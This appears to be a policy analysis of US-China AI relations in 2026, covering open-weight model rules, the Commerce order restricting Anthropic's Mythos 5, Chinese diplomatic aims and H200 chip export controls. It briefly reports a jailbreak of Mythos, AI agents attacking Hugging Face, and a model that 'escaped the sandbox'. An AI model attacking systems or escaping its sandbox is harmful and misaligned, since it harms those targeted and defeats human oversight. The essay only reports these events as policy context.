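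Suppose the two governments agreed that nobody should publish the weights of a model above a certain level of ability. The rule would not mention any country, and it would be a sensible precaution against terrorists. Anthropic and OpenAI could keep selling their best models, but Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba would have to change how they do business. Alibaba gives its Qwen models away to attract customers to its cloud service, Sharma writes, and Moonshot's income from paid access to its models has reportedly tripled since it released K3. Chinese officials could easily see the rule as an American attempt to hold back competitors, even if the Americans proposing it sincerely feared terrorism.

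Washington's response to K3 would have strengthened that suspicion. The administration was reportedly considering putting Moonshot on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, and making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". These measures single out companies because they are Chinese and would not apply to an equally dangerous American open-weight model.

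Restrictions would also hurt Americans. MacCarthy cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Restrictions also face legal obstacles. Thorlin (2026) writes in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Sharma doubts that a complete ban on downloading them would be lawful.

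The administration's own safety review apparently excludes open-weight models. If so, Bessent raised a risk with Beijing that his government had decided not to review at home. MacCarthy considers the exclusion a negotiating mistake as well as a safety gap. He argues that Chinese companies would have a commercial reason to cooperate if every model had to pass a safety review before entering the American market.

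The conflict over open weights may shrink if Beijing restricts them for its own reasons. In July MacCarthy wrote that China was moving towards a system in which its most capable models would be closed and available only to approved users. Chinese leaders feared that the United States could turn such models against Chinese networks. Sharma wrote in September that Beijing was reportedly considering export controls on the weights of its most advanced models. Neither describes a rule already in force, and Moonshot published K3's weights two weeks after MacCarthy's article appeared. Still, a Chinese decision to keep the best models closed would give Washington much of what it wanted against non-state actors without any American concession.

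### Whether Washington had one position

The president, two of his cabinet secretaries and Congress wanted different policies on AI models, and some of them changed position within weeks. Forecasters writing in May and June often described what "Washington" wanted as if it had a single position.

Trump first delayed an executive order that would have set up voluntary reporting of advanced models because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). On 2 June he issued a weaker version, Executive Order 14409. It asked developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, down from 90 days in an earlier plan. Developers did not have to take part, and the order expressly created no licensing requirement, according to Mondaq.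 The order dealt mainly with cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, saw this as part of a shift away from the AI safety concerns of the Biden administration's order.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed a restriction that looked very much like licensing. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone.

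Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had reportedly shown the administration a jailbreak, which made the White House worry about China's access to Mythos, according to RANE (2026). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so the dispute remains unresolved.

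The order's terms indicate that Commerce was trying to control which countries' citizens could use American models. The order excluded a British bank and a Canadian researcher along with Chinese military intelligence, while an American criminal could have kept his account if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality. An order aimed at non-state actors would have had quite different terms. Commerce also made no use of the dialogue that Bessent was preparing.

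Commerce was also stretching the law. Export controls had previously covered AI chips and, briefly under Biden, model weights. Rozenshtein calls the June order the first use of these controls to restrict access to an AI model, and doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an "export". Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) attributes the new reading of the law to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

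The order clashed with other parts of the administration's policy. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, called it "baffling" from a government that was loosening other export controls, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The administration was also running a programme to promote American AI abroad. A source in the technology industry warned in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that foreign customers would hesitate to buy models that Washington might switch off. Fortune (2026) predicted that some of them would turn to open models (including Chinese ones), which no developer or government can withdraw. In that case, Commerce's attempt to keep American models from China would have made it harder to keep capable models from non-state actors.

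Lutnick retreated within two weeks. In a letter to Anthropic, he wrote that "appropriate safeguards" now allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, Tech Policy Press reported. More than 100 American companies and institutions regained access, according to *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its customers on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and it waited until July for approval to release the model widely.

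Conner calls the result a licensing system in all but name. The administration finished its "voluntary framework" in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still could not establish which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Beijing would also need to know whether sharing is banned, since a ban would limit any joint testing to a comparison of methods.

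Congress wanted more control than Trump did over both Chinese access and American developers. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. Two House committees were investigating the security risks of Chinese models, and seven senators urged the Commerce Department to scrutinise them, comparing them to the Huawei equipment Congress had paid to remove from American telephone networks. But according to Sharma, the restrictions Congress had enacted by September applied only to what the government buys and uses. For American developers, members proposed independent audits and security tests in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, and Tech Policy Press lists another bill that would make Commerce tell congressional leaders about serious AI incidents.

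The table compares the four on each kind of control.

| | Keeping models from non-state actors | Keeping US models from China | Overseeing US developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bessent | Proposed a joint protocol with Beijing | Threatened sanctions over distillation | Led the Treasury's work on AI cyber threats |
| Trump | Spoke of guardrails without naming any | His White House accused Chinese actors of mass copying | Chose a voluntary scheme and ruled out licensing |
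| Commerce Department | Its June order was not designed for this | Barred all foreign nationals from two models | Decided who could use Mythos 5 |
| Congress | Members disagreed about whether talks with China would help | The House voted to control remote access | Members proposed audits, tests and incident reports |

Some of these differences reflect a division of labour. Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer handled China, while Lutnick led the AI discussions at a G20 meeting in September. But the president never settled how much control he wanted. When he agreed to the incident channel that month, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails, according to The Straits Times.

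This made it hard for Bessent to offer much in return for Chinese cooperation. Commerce had shown in June that it could cut off foreign users of an American model with a single letter, so a Treasury promise about access would have meant little without Lutnick's agreement. Bessent could more easily promise to exchange warnings and testing methods, which did not require Commerce to give up any powers.

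## Beijing's aim of development, equal standing and a say in the rules

The sceptics' second premise is that Beijing wants cooperation on developing AI and an end to US chip restrictions. Chinese officials did ask for cooperation on development throughout 2026, but sometimes they meant joint work with Americans, sometimes freedom from American restrictions, and sometimes help for developing countries. Only freedom from restrictions would require Washington to give up an existing policy, so the premise supports a pessimistic forecast only to the extent that Beijing was asking for an end to those restrictions.

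### Joint work and freedom from restrictions

Chinese officials talked about joint work mostly when addressing Americans. On 17 June Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, told a US-China Business Council gala dinner that the two countries had complementary strengths in AI. He asked American business to help break down technical, market and industrial barriers, according to TMTPost's *中国驻美大使：让人工智能成为中美合作的新疆域、人类创新发展的新阶梯* (2026). People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States in a commentary. *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says* (Tian, 2026) described the commentary as one of Beijing's clearest statements on the subject.

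Xie had used the same phrase in May, in a Newsweek interview, *China Ambassador Talks Trump Visit, Iran War and ‘Chinamaxxing’* (O'Connor, 2026). His example of successful cooperation was an unnamed company from Indiana. When Chinese rivals caught up, the company set up its second-largest research centre in China, and its revenue there grew by 10 percent. But he was answering a question about competition in general. When the interviewer asked about AI, Xie named no joint project and did not suggest that the two countries build models together.

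He was more definite about what Washington should stop doing. He told O'Connor that the world did not want an "Iron Curtain" in AI, "nor attempts at technological enclosure". In a second interview with Newsweek, after Xi's visit to Washington in September, he said that "technological decoupling, enclosure, and self-isolation are the real recipe for risk", according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026).

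Xi made a similar complaint in more general terms on 17 July, in his keynote speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He asked all countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" (Xi, *Full text*, 2026). He did not name the United States or mention chips, but US export controls are the best-known case of a government restricting AI technology for security reasons. In August Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, said nobody should let "a few countries or companies" monopolise AI resources, and that he wanted to break "resource bottlenecks for all countries" (*Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, 2026).

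This is good evidence for the sceptics' premise. The most concrete thing Chinese officials wanted from the United States was freedom from restrictions, although Beijing's attitude to buying American chips was more complicated than its speeches suggested.

### Help for developing countries

Xi's most specific promises were to other countries. He told the Shanghai conference that over the next five years China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars. It would set up AI application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. It would also enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a Chinese AI-based weather-warning system.

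The day before the speech, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. The founders included Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela. At least seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University. The conference also produced two action plans, one on AI cooperation and development and one on ethical governance, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

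China doesn't need American permission for this kind of development cooperation. It can train officials in Togo whether or not the AI dialogue succeeds, so such cooperation can't be the unmet demand the sceptics had in mind.

It does make the two countries rivals for influence. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that the new organisation was a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to get developing countries to rely on Chinese AI technology. She thought the offer more attractive than China's earlier, mostly unsuccessful attempts to found such organisations, but wanted to see a broader range of members before believing in it. More members signed in July, but this did not settle her doubt. Johanna Costigan, also writing for DigiChina, thought China's offer would appeal to the many countries that have no frontier AI companies. But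 she doubted that Beijing would honour its promise to respect other cultures when politics got in the way. For example, she could not imagine Beijing supporting a language model that Taiwan is building on its own government data and in traditional Chinese characters.

Xi told the conference that countries should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", and China's free open-weight models are a large part of what it can offer poorer countries. A US-Chinese rule against publishing the most capable models would therefore weaken Beijing's foreign policy as well as Chinese companies' business.

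Xie defended open models in his September interview, saying that a Chinese open-weight model "came to the rescue" after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* confirms that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to stop the attack. Xie concluded that openness does "not create insecurity", but the episode shows only that an open model can help defenders, and attackers can download the same model.

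### Development and security in Chinese doctrine

Official Chinese statements nearly always mention development and security together. Sun Xiaobo compared them to "the two wings of a bird". Guo's May statement also paired them, and in his May interview with O'Connor, Xie asked both sides to "put equal emphasis on development and security".

The pairing allows Beijing to answer an American proposal on safety with a demand for access to technology. It also commits Chinese officials to taking safety seriously. Sun said that without security "there will not be any development", and that some models could reportedly attack critical infrastructure. He pointed to China's measures on generative AI services, its AI safety framework and the laws it was preparing. Xi called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. After the speech, Schaefer expected China to test models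 more before release and set stricter rules on what its companies could publish. Beijing therefore wants control as well as development, but it objects to foreigners controlling Chinese AI companies. It controls them more tightly than Trump was willing to control American ones.

The doctrine goes back to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in 2023. Sun listed what China had done since then to carry it out: a UN General Assembly resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, which passed by consensus, then an action plan on the same subject, an international cooperation initiative, and the new organisation in Shanghai. Most of these measures aim to spread the benefits of AI, and none sets limits on frontier models.

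Sun called the United Nations the "main channel" for governing AI worldwide and wanted developing countries to have more say there. China has an interest in this because developing countries hold most of the votes in the General Assembly and many of them are on good terms with Beijing. In the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), researchers at Fudan University suggested that talks between the United States and China deal mainly with risks, including accidents, misuse, military AI and crises, while countries work out together how to share AI's benefits.

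That is expert opinion, but it fits what Chinese officials did in 2026. If Beijing continues to keep the AI dialogue separate from the question of who writes the world's AI rules, the dialogue can make progress without settling that question. Using the talks to spread American standards, as Bessent wants, would disrupt that separation.

### Equal standing and "strategic stability"

At the May summit, Trump and Xi agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", and Chinese officials have presented the AI dialogue as part of it. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, compared how the two governments explained the phrase. In Washington, "strategic stability" often means reducing the risks between rival powers. Beijing also takes it to mean that the United States should respect China's political system and "core interests", above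 all Taiwan, keep competition within limits, and stop treating competition as the main feature of the relationship.

Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the phrase would guide relations for "the next three years and beyond", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He wanted "positive stability where cooperation is the mainstay". China Policy's *'constructive strategic stability'* notes that a People's Daily commentary said the two countries should become partners rather than rivals. Liu concluded that in Beijing the United States had emphasised transactions, while China had emphasised "hierarchy, status, and rules of conduct".

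A change of wording in September supports her reading. In May, the White House said the relationship would rest on "fairness and reciprocity". The Chinese list of results from Xi's Washington visit, reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), has "respect, fairness, reciprocity". *In Washington, Xi got the word he wanted* (Yew, 2026) treats the added "respect" as a Chinese diplomatic success. Peking University's Institute for Global Cooperation and Understanding says mutual respect includes "treating one another as equals" and setting red lines on questions such as Taiwan.

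Equal standing in the AI talks is easy to grant when both sides take on the same duty, such as warning each other about serious incidents, because neither has to admit that it is behind. It is harder to grant if Washington expects Chinese companies to pass tests that Americans designed. According to AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May that China would not accept "being folded passively" into assessment or compliance systems that the United States defined alone. Bessent's remark about the American lead was bound to annoy people who shared this view, but Beijing still confirmed the dialogue five days later.

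China's idea of strategic stability puts Taiwan at the centre of its relationship with the US, so a dispute over arms sales to the island could interrupt the AI dialogue even if both delegations were satisfied with the talks.

### What Chinese experts proposed

The newsletter AI Safety in China summarised proposals that four Chinese experts and institutes published around the time of the May summit. None of the four speaks for the government, but their writing influences the debate in China, and they were more specific than the officials.

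Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, thought the idea of an "AI race" increased mistrust and weakened the incentives for safety. She called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. Instead she wanted the two sides to compare how they evaluate AI safety, rehearse their responses to AI emergencies, agree on terminology, and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The governments agreed on such a channel four months later. She does not seem to have expected quick results on terminology, as she also covered the importance of shared terms in a podcast on the dialogue, the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026). One of her guests came from the research institute of Alibaba, a company that any rule on open models would affect directly.

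Her colleague Sun Chenghao started from the one substantial agreement the two countries already had, their presidents' November 2024 affirmation that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sun proposed extending the agreement to Britain, France and Russia, and working out detailed procedures for assessing the risks. He thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic, so the two sides would have to agree on which uses to rule out. He also suggested using AI for public health and climate work, the closest any of the four came to proposing joint development.

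Cai argued that when either country seeks safety through a technological lead, both become less secure unless they share some guardrails. Her conditions for cooperation were that it be reciprocal, keep to high-risk matters such as cyberattacks and nuclear command, and not turn AI governance into a club of a few powers. The second condition is partly a defence against American restrictions, since she did not want security to become an "all-purpose justification" for controls on open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange.

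The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, made the fourth proposal. It cited Anthropic's Mythos as a sign of how fast AI was advancing, and argued that only China and the United States had the capacity to lead the world towards effective governance. That is closer to Bessent's view of two AI superpowers than to Cai's warning about clubs, so Chinese experts also disagreed with each other about who should write the rules.

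In the newsletter's summaries, none of the four made cooperation on safety conditional on relief from export controls. This is only weak evidence against the sceptical argument, because the newsletter is about AI safety and may have left out complaints about chips. The Fudan researchers expected the talks to "lean toward trade related issues", including export controls, because trade negotiators were organising them.

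### Risks that both sides named

Bessent's main concern in May was misuse of AI by non-state actors. American researchers have often worried about loss of control, where AI systems act in ways people can no longer correct or stop. If Beijing cared only about development, Chinese texts would contain little about either risk. The table shows what each speaker or author said about them.

| | Status | Misuse | Loss of control |
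|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, July | Official policy | "Abuses and malicious use", by nobody in particular | Wants measures to "forestall loss of control" |
| Sun Xiaobo, August | Official policy | Abuse and malicious use, with infrastructure at risk | AI must stay under human control |
| Xie Feng, September | Official statement | "Misuse and abuse", by nobody in particular | Mentions a model that "escaped the sandbox" |
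| Xiao Qian, May | Expert opinion | Non-state actors with cyber or biological weapons | Malfunctions that look like deliberate attacks |
| Sun Chenghao, May | Expert opinion | Terrorists | AI agents out of control |
| Cai Cuihong, May | Expert opinion | Cyberattacks and fraud | Autonomous systems out of control |
| CICIR, May | Expert opinion | Not in the summary | Could cause nuclear, biological, financial and other crises |
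| Fudan researchers, May | Expert opinion | Terrorists and criminals with open-source models | Frontier models failing or out of control |

Three of the five expert texts name non-state actors or terrorists, and four name loss of control. This suggests that the two capitals were worried about similar problems. In late September Xie said the next round of talks was meant to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", which is close to what Bessent had asked for in May. But Xie kept the other half of the Chinese formula. Sputnik's *中国驻美大使：中美应在人工智能领域合作，以避免人类走向没落* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange views on AI's benefits as well as its risks.

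The officials were vague about who might misuse AI, which leaves room for disagreement. A Chinese official who fears that American agencies will use Mythos against Chinese networks could count those agencies as misusers, along with the criminals and terrorists Bessent mentioned.

"Loss of control" is also ambiguous. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, noted in DigiChina's *Forum* that Xi's July speech was his first known mention of the risk in connection with AI. But she was not sure that Chinese leaders shared Western safety researchers' fear that AI systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend. In Chinese policy, "control" can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The day before the speech, the party's main theoretical journal published an essay that leaned towards an even wider meaning,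 which included preserving human judgment.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group still saw a real change in how Chinese leaders talk about safety. They used to mention it near the end of their speeches, because Chinese models were too weak for extreme risks to seem urgent. Safety moved up as those models approached the American frontier. Lu could not say whether the change came from conviction or opportunism, or whether action would follow. If she is right that interest in safety grows as China catches up, the priorities that the sceptics described in May may not last.

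### American safety proposals as containment

The suspicion that American safety talk is a trap for China also appeared in the Chinese press. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down for safety reasons. He also urged Washington to tighten chip controls on China and act against distillation by Chinese companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that the United States would lose its edge over China if there were a moratorium.

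The Global Times, a newspaper under People's Daily, asked Chinese experts about this debate, and Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) republished its article. The experts thought both camps wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert, predicted that no American company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, said the companies needed an excuse because their huge investments had not yet given them a decisive lead.

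Amodei gave this interpretation some support by asking for a slowdown and tighter controls on China in the same appeal. But the experts' argument is too flexible. If supporting a slowdown and opposing one are both ways of containing China, nothing an American says about AI could count against it. Amodei also did not speak for the US government, which disagreed with him about slowing down.

Of the Chinese commentators, Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, came closest to making the full sceptical argument. Asia Times (2026) reported his forecast that the September talks would yield "a handful of toothless risk management clauses". He thought China really cared about access to technology and easing export controls, on which Washington would not compromise. He also thought the Americans were using the talks to write global rules that would keep other countries at a permanent disadvantage, while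 China wanted only a fairer say in those rules. The news site Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) gave the background to such fears, describing a campaign to "hem in" Chinese technology that began under the first Trump administration with the blacklisting of Huawei.

None of this was official policy. On 21 September, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a question about the American debate in milder terms than the Global Times. He warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive development, but did not accuse Washington of using safety as a pretext.

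The party's own press also tried to protect the talks. On 25 June People's Daily Online's *AI for good major countries should shoulder their responsibility* (2026) accused "some US institutions, technology companies and political figures" of smearing Chinese AI and putting up barriers. It contrasted them with the consensus between the two presidents, so that Chinese readers could be angry with American companies and politicians and still support the dialogue. Xie told Newsweek in September that the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes". Chinese officials could defend guardrails at home more easily if both countries accepted the same ones.

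## Chip export controls and the idea of trading chips for safety

Only Washington can lift American restrictions on China, the most important of which are the export controls on chips. If Beijing badly wants these controls lifted, the second half of premise 2 is true and Washington has something to trade. But in 2026 Washington licensed large sales of one advanced chip to China, and Beijing kept most of those chips out of the country. In November Washington tightened other parts of the controls, and Beijing threatened to retaliate.

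### What the controls cover and why computing power matters

AI developers need computing power both to train a model and to run it. In training, thousands of chips process enormous amounts of data for weeks or months while adjusting the model's parameters. Running the model requires new calculations for every answer, so a company with fewer chips can serve fewer customers and run fewer AI agents. A chip shortage also slows research, because developers test many ideas on small models before they train a large one.

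The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the controls, mainly for military reasons. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) argues that large amounts of computing power can be used to train and run models that help a hostile country develop weapons of mass destruction, spy on computer networks or spread disinformation. This concern about hostile countries differs from Bessent's concern about non-state actors.

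The United States has controlled exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022 and has widened the rules several times, as the law firm Morrison Foerster recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rules cover finished chips and, separately, chipmaking machines. They also apply to many foreign products that depend on American technology, so a chip made in Taiwan usually needs an American licence too.

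How much a licence requirement restricts exports depends on how officials treat applications. They refuse almost all of them under a "presumption of denial", but an applicant who meets the conditions has a real chance under case-by-case review. Washington can therefore ease the controls substantially without removing any chip from the control list.

Chinese companies found ways around the early rules. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, American officials underestimated how far developers could get by combining many weaker chips, which is inefficient but works. The controls were also meant to stop Chinese factories from making chips more advanced than the 14- to 16-nanometre generation (smaller numbers mean denser circuits), but in September 2023 a Huawei phone turned out to contain a 7-nanometre processor from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC.

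Chinese companies could also get around the rules legally by renting time on chips they could not buy, for example in a Malaysian data centre. The US government had not counted the sale of cloud computing as an export for nearly twenty years, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

### How few H200s reached China

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to Chinese customers, provided the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) put this into effect on 15 January by changing its license review policy for chips below two technical limits from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

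The first limit is on "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip's TPP must be below 21,000. By Nvidia's published figures, the H200 does about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The second limit is on how fast the chip exchanges data with its memory. The limit is 6,500 gigabytes a second, and the H200's speed is 4,800. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained banned.

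Exporters also had to certify that there were enough chips for American buyers, submit the chips to independent testing in the United States, and check their customers and any remote users, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

Nvidia received its first licences early in 2026. In March its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had permission to supply "many customers" in China and was starting production. The Star reported that Chinese companies had placed orders but later told Nvidia they could not complete them. In April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said no H200s had been exported because Beijing had not let its companies buy any.

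At the time of the May summit, Commerce had approved around 10 Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Each could buy up to 75,000 chips, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The total limit was therefore about 750,000 chips, but Nvidia had not delivered any.

The first deliveries came in the summer. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that the number shipped was "trivial", as Lucy Quaggin reported for the South China Morning Post in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’* (2026). In August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which summarised the story, said the US allowed each company up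 to 100,000. Either Commerce had raised the allowance since May or one of the two reports was wrong.

Beijing wanted the two companies to keep the rest of their chips outside mainland China so that Chinese chipmakers could grow. It allowed shipments to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system. It had also begun issuing import licences for the mainland case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By then a Chinese company needed permission from both governments to import an H200, and Beijing was the stricter of the two.

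Nvidia stopped counting on the Chinese market. In August, after the first H200 chips shipped to China, it still forecast no data-centre revenue from the country, according to Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026). In November, it forecast total revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, again assuming no data-centre chip sales to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

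Premise 3 holds that neither government will give the other what it wants. Washington partly gave way on chips by allowing H200 sales, and it asked for money and security checks in return. Trump attached no condition about AI safety, and nobody proposed exchanging chips for safety commitments, so the sales can't show whether Beijing would accept such an exchange.

### Whether chips came up at the May summit

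In a Bloomberg TV interview on 14 May, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer described the controls on chips as "not a major topic" at the summit, which leaves room for a brief mention. The next day he said flatly that the two sides "did not talk about chip export controls", according to Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026).

On his flight home, Trump first denied that the H200 had come up, then said that China had not approved purchases because "they want to develop their own", and then said that the chip had come up. He added that "something could happen on that".

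Greer's and Trump's later accounts are compatible. Greer was talking about the controls, which are American rules. Trump was talking about purchases of the H200, a chip Washington had already cleared, and Greer said that week that China would decide on those purchases. Most likely, the H200 came up but the two sides did not negotiate over the controls. If so, it was the Americans who hoped for a concession, since they wanted Beijing to let Nvidia's customers buy the chip.

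### How much Beijing wants the controls gone

Trivium, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, concluded from the summit that Beijing no longer treats relief from chip controls as a top priority. Trivium thinks the controls are useful to Chinese officials because they force Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, which gives domestic chipmakers time to catch up. In its view, Beijing can accept the existing controls as long as Washington does not suddenly make them much tougher. MLex gave much the same explanation for the summit's silence on chips.

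Beijing's treatment of American chips supports this reading. In 2025 it turned away the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip. In the spring of 2026 Chinese companies dropped their H200 orders, and in the summer Beijing let in only a small part of what Washington had licensed. Chinese companies also had more alternatives than before. Chinese-made AI chips made up more than 41 percent of shipments in China in 2025, and the DeepSeek-V4 model could run on several of them, including Huawei's, according to Fudan University.

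On the other reading, Beijing still wants the controls gone and rejected only the terms on offer. It kept complaining after the H200 became available. On 4 June, after the US Commerce Department moved to close what it called loopholes in the chip rules, He Yongqian of China's Commerce Ministry urged Washington to "correct its erroneous practices as soon as possible" (Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026)).

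The Fudan researchers explained why a government might make such demands and still refuse the chips. The H200s had to pass through the United States for testing, which raised fears that someone would tamper with them or install a backdoor. Paying Washington a share of the price would also mean accepting its authority over the supply chain. They expected China to reject "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair access to the market. They complained that American officials blamed Chinese buyers for the missing sales while ignoring the effect of the US conditions.

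That explanation fits the spring better than the summer. In August the American conditions were still in place, but Beijing let in about 20,000 chips and told the companies to use the rest elsewhere. If it had mainly feared backdoors, it would have had reason to keep the chips away from ByteDance and Tencent altogether, although a compromised chip in Hong Kong might worry it less than one in a mainland data centre. Protecting Chinese chipmakers, the reason given in the Financial Times report, explains both decisions.

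The two readings are also less opposed than they seem, because a government can object to a restriction on principle and still be unwilling to concede much to have it removed. Chinese officials consistently called the controls unjust, but in the case of the H200 they chose to protect their own industry over getting more American computing power. Premise 2 is right about what Beijing says it wants but overstates how much Beijing would give up for more chips of the kind Washington was willing to sell.

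Blackwell chips might be worth more to Beijing because Chinese factories would find them harder to match. Washington has not offered them, so nobody knows whether Beijing would turn them away. Domino Theory noted in May that Washington had not agreed to loosen controls even on the B30A, a Blackwell chip designed for China. In an interview after the summit, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell leading technology to a country that could "reverse engineer it and leapfrog it". The American half of premise 3 looks sound for the best chips.

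### Chipmaking machines and the MATCH Act

A chipmaking machine lets its owner produce new chips for years without seeking a licence each time, whereas a finished chip adds a fixed amount of computing power until it wears out or becomes obsolete. A country that wants to stop depending on American chips therefore needs such machines all the more, at least until it can build equally good ones. The evidence that Beijing can do without the H200 does not show how much it wants relief from export controls on the machines.

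The United States cannot control China's access to chipmaking machines by itself, because some of the most important ones come from the Netherlands and Japan. If American companies alone stopped selling, Chinese factories could buy more from their foreign competitors. To win over allies, the Biden administration exempted countries from parts of its rules if they adopted similar ones, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes.

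Members of Congress wanted more pressure. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, aims to align allies' controls on crucial chipmaking equipment with American ones so that Chinese factories have fewer suppliers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it before the May summit. In mid-November senators were still considering proposals to compel the Netherlands, Japan and other allies to match American restrictions, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

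The MATCH Act shows how hard it would be to include chipmaking machines in a bargain with Beijing, though Beijing might value that concession most. Easing controls on machines would probably help China's self-sufficiency more than easing them on the H200. It would also be a bigger concession for Washington, because the US can stop selling chips if China breaks a safety promise, but it can't take back machines that are already running in a Shanghai factory. Trump could ease the H200 rules through the Commerce Department, but to ease the controls on machines he would have to resist members of both parties who want them tightened.

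### The dispute over chips for safety

"Chips for safety" is a proposal for the United States to ease chip export controls in exchange for Chinese commitments on AI safety. American commentators debated it in May. Some thought the controls made serious talks possible, while others thought the controls hindered them.

Chris McGuire, the former Biden administration official who wanted to combine the talks with tighter controls, also had a longer-term reason for the controls. He thought a larger American lead would let Washington write the AI rules it considers best and then push China to adopt them.

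The best reply to McGuire is that tighter controls may not produce a lasting lead. CSIS noted that Nvidia's Huang and other opponents argue that the controls speed up China's own chip industry. The controls also can't prevent distillation. CSIS put the American lead at months rather than years. If China caught up while the controls were in force, Washington would have lost its leverage and given Beijing good reason to distrust the rules Washington was offering. McGuire could answer that chips still determine how many models a country can train and run, even if distillation helps it copy a particular one.

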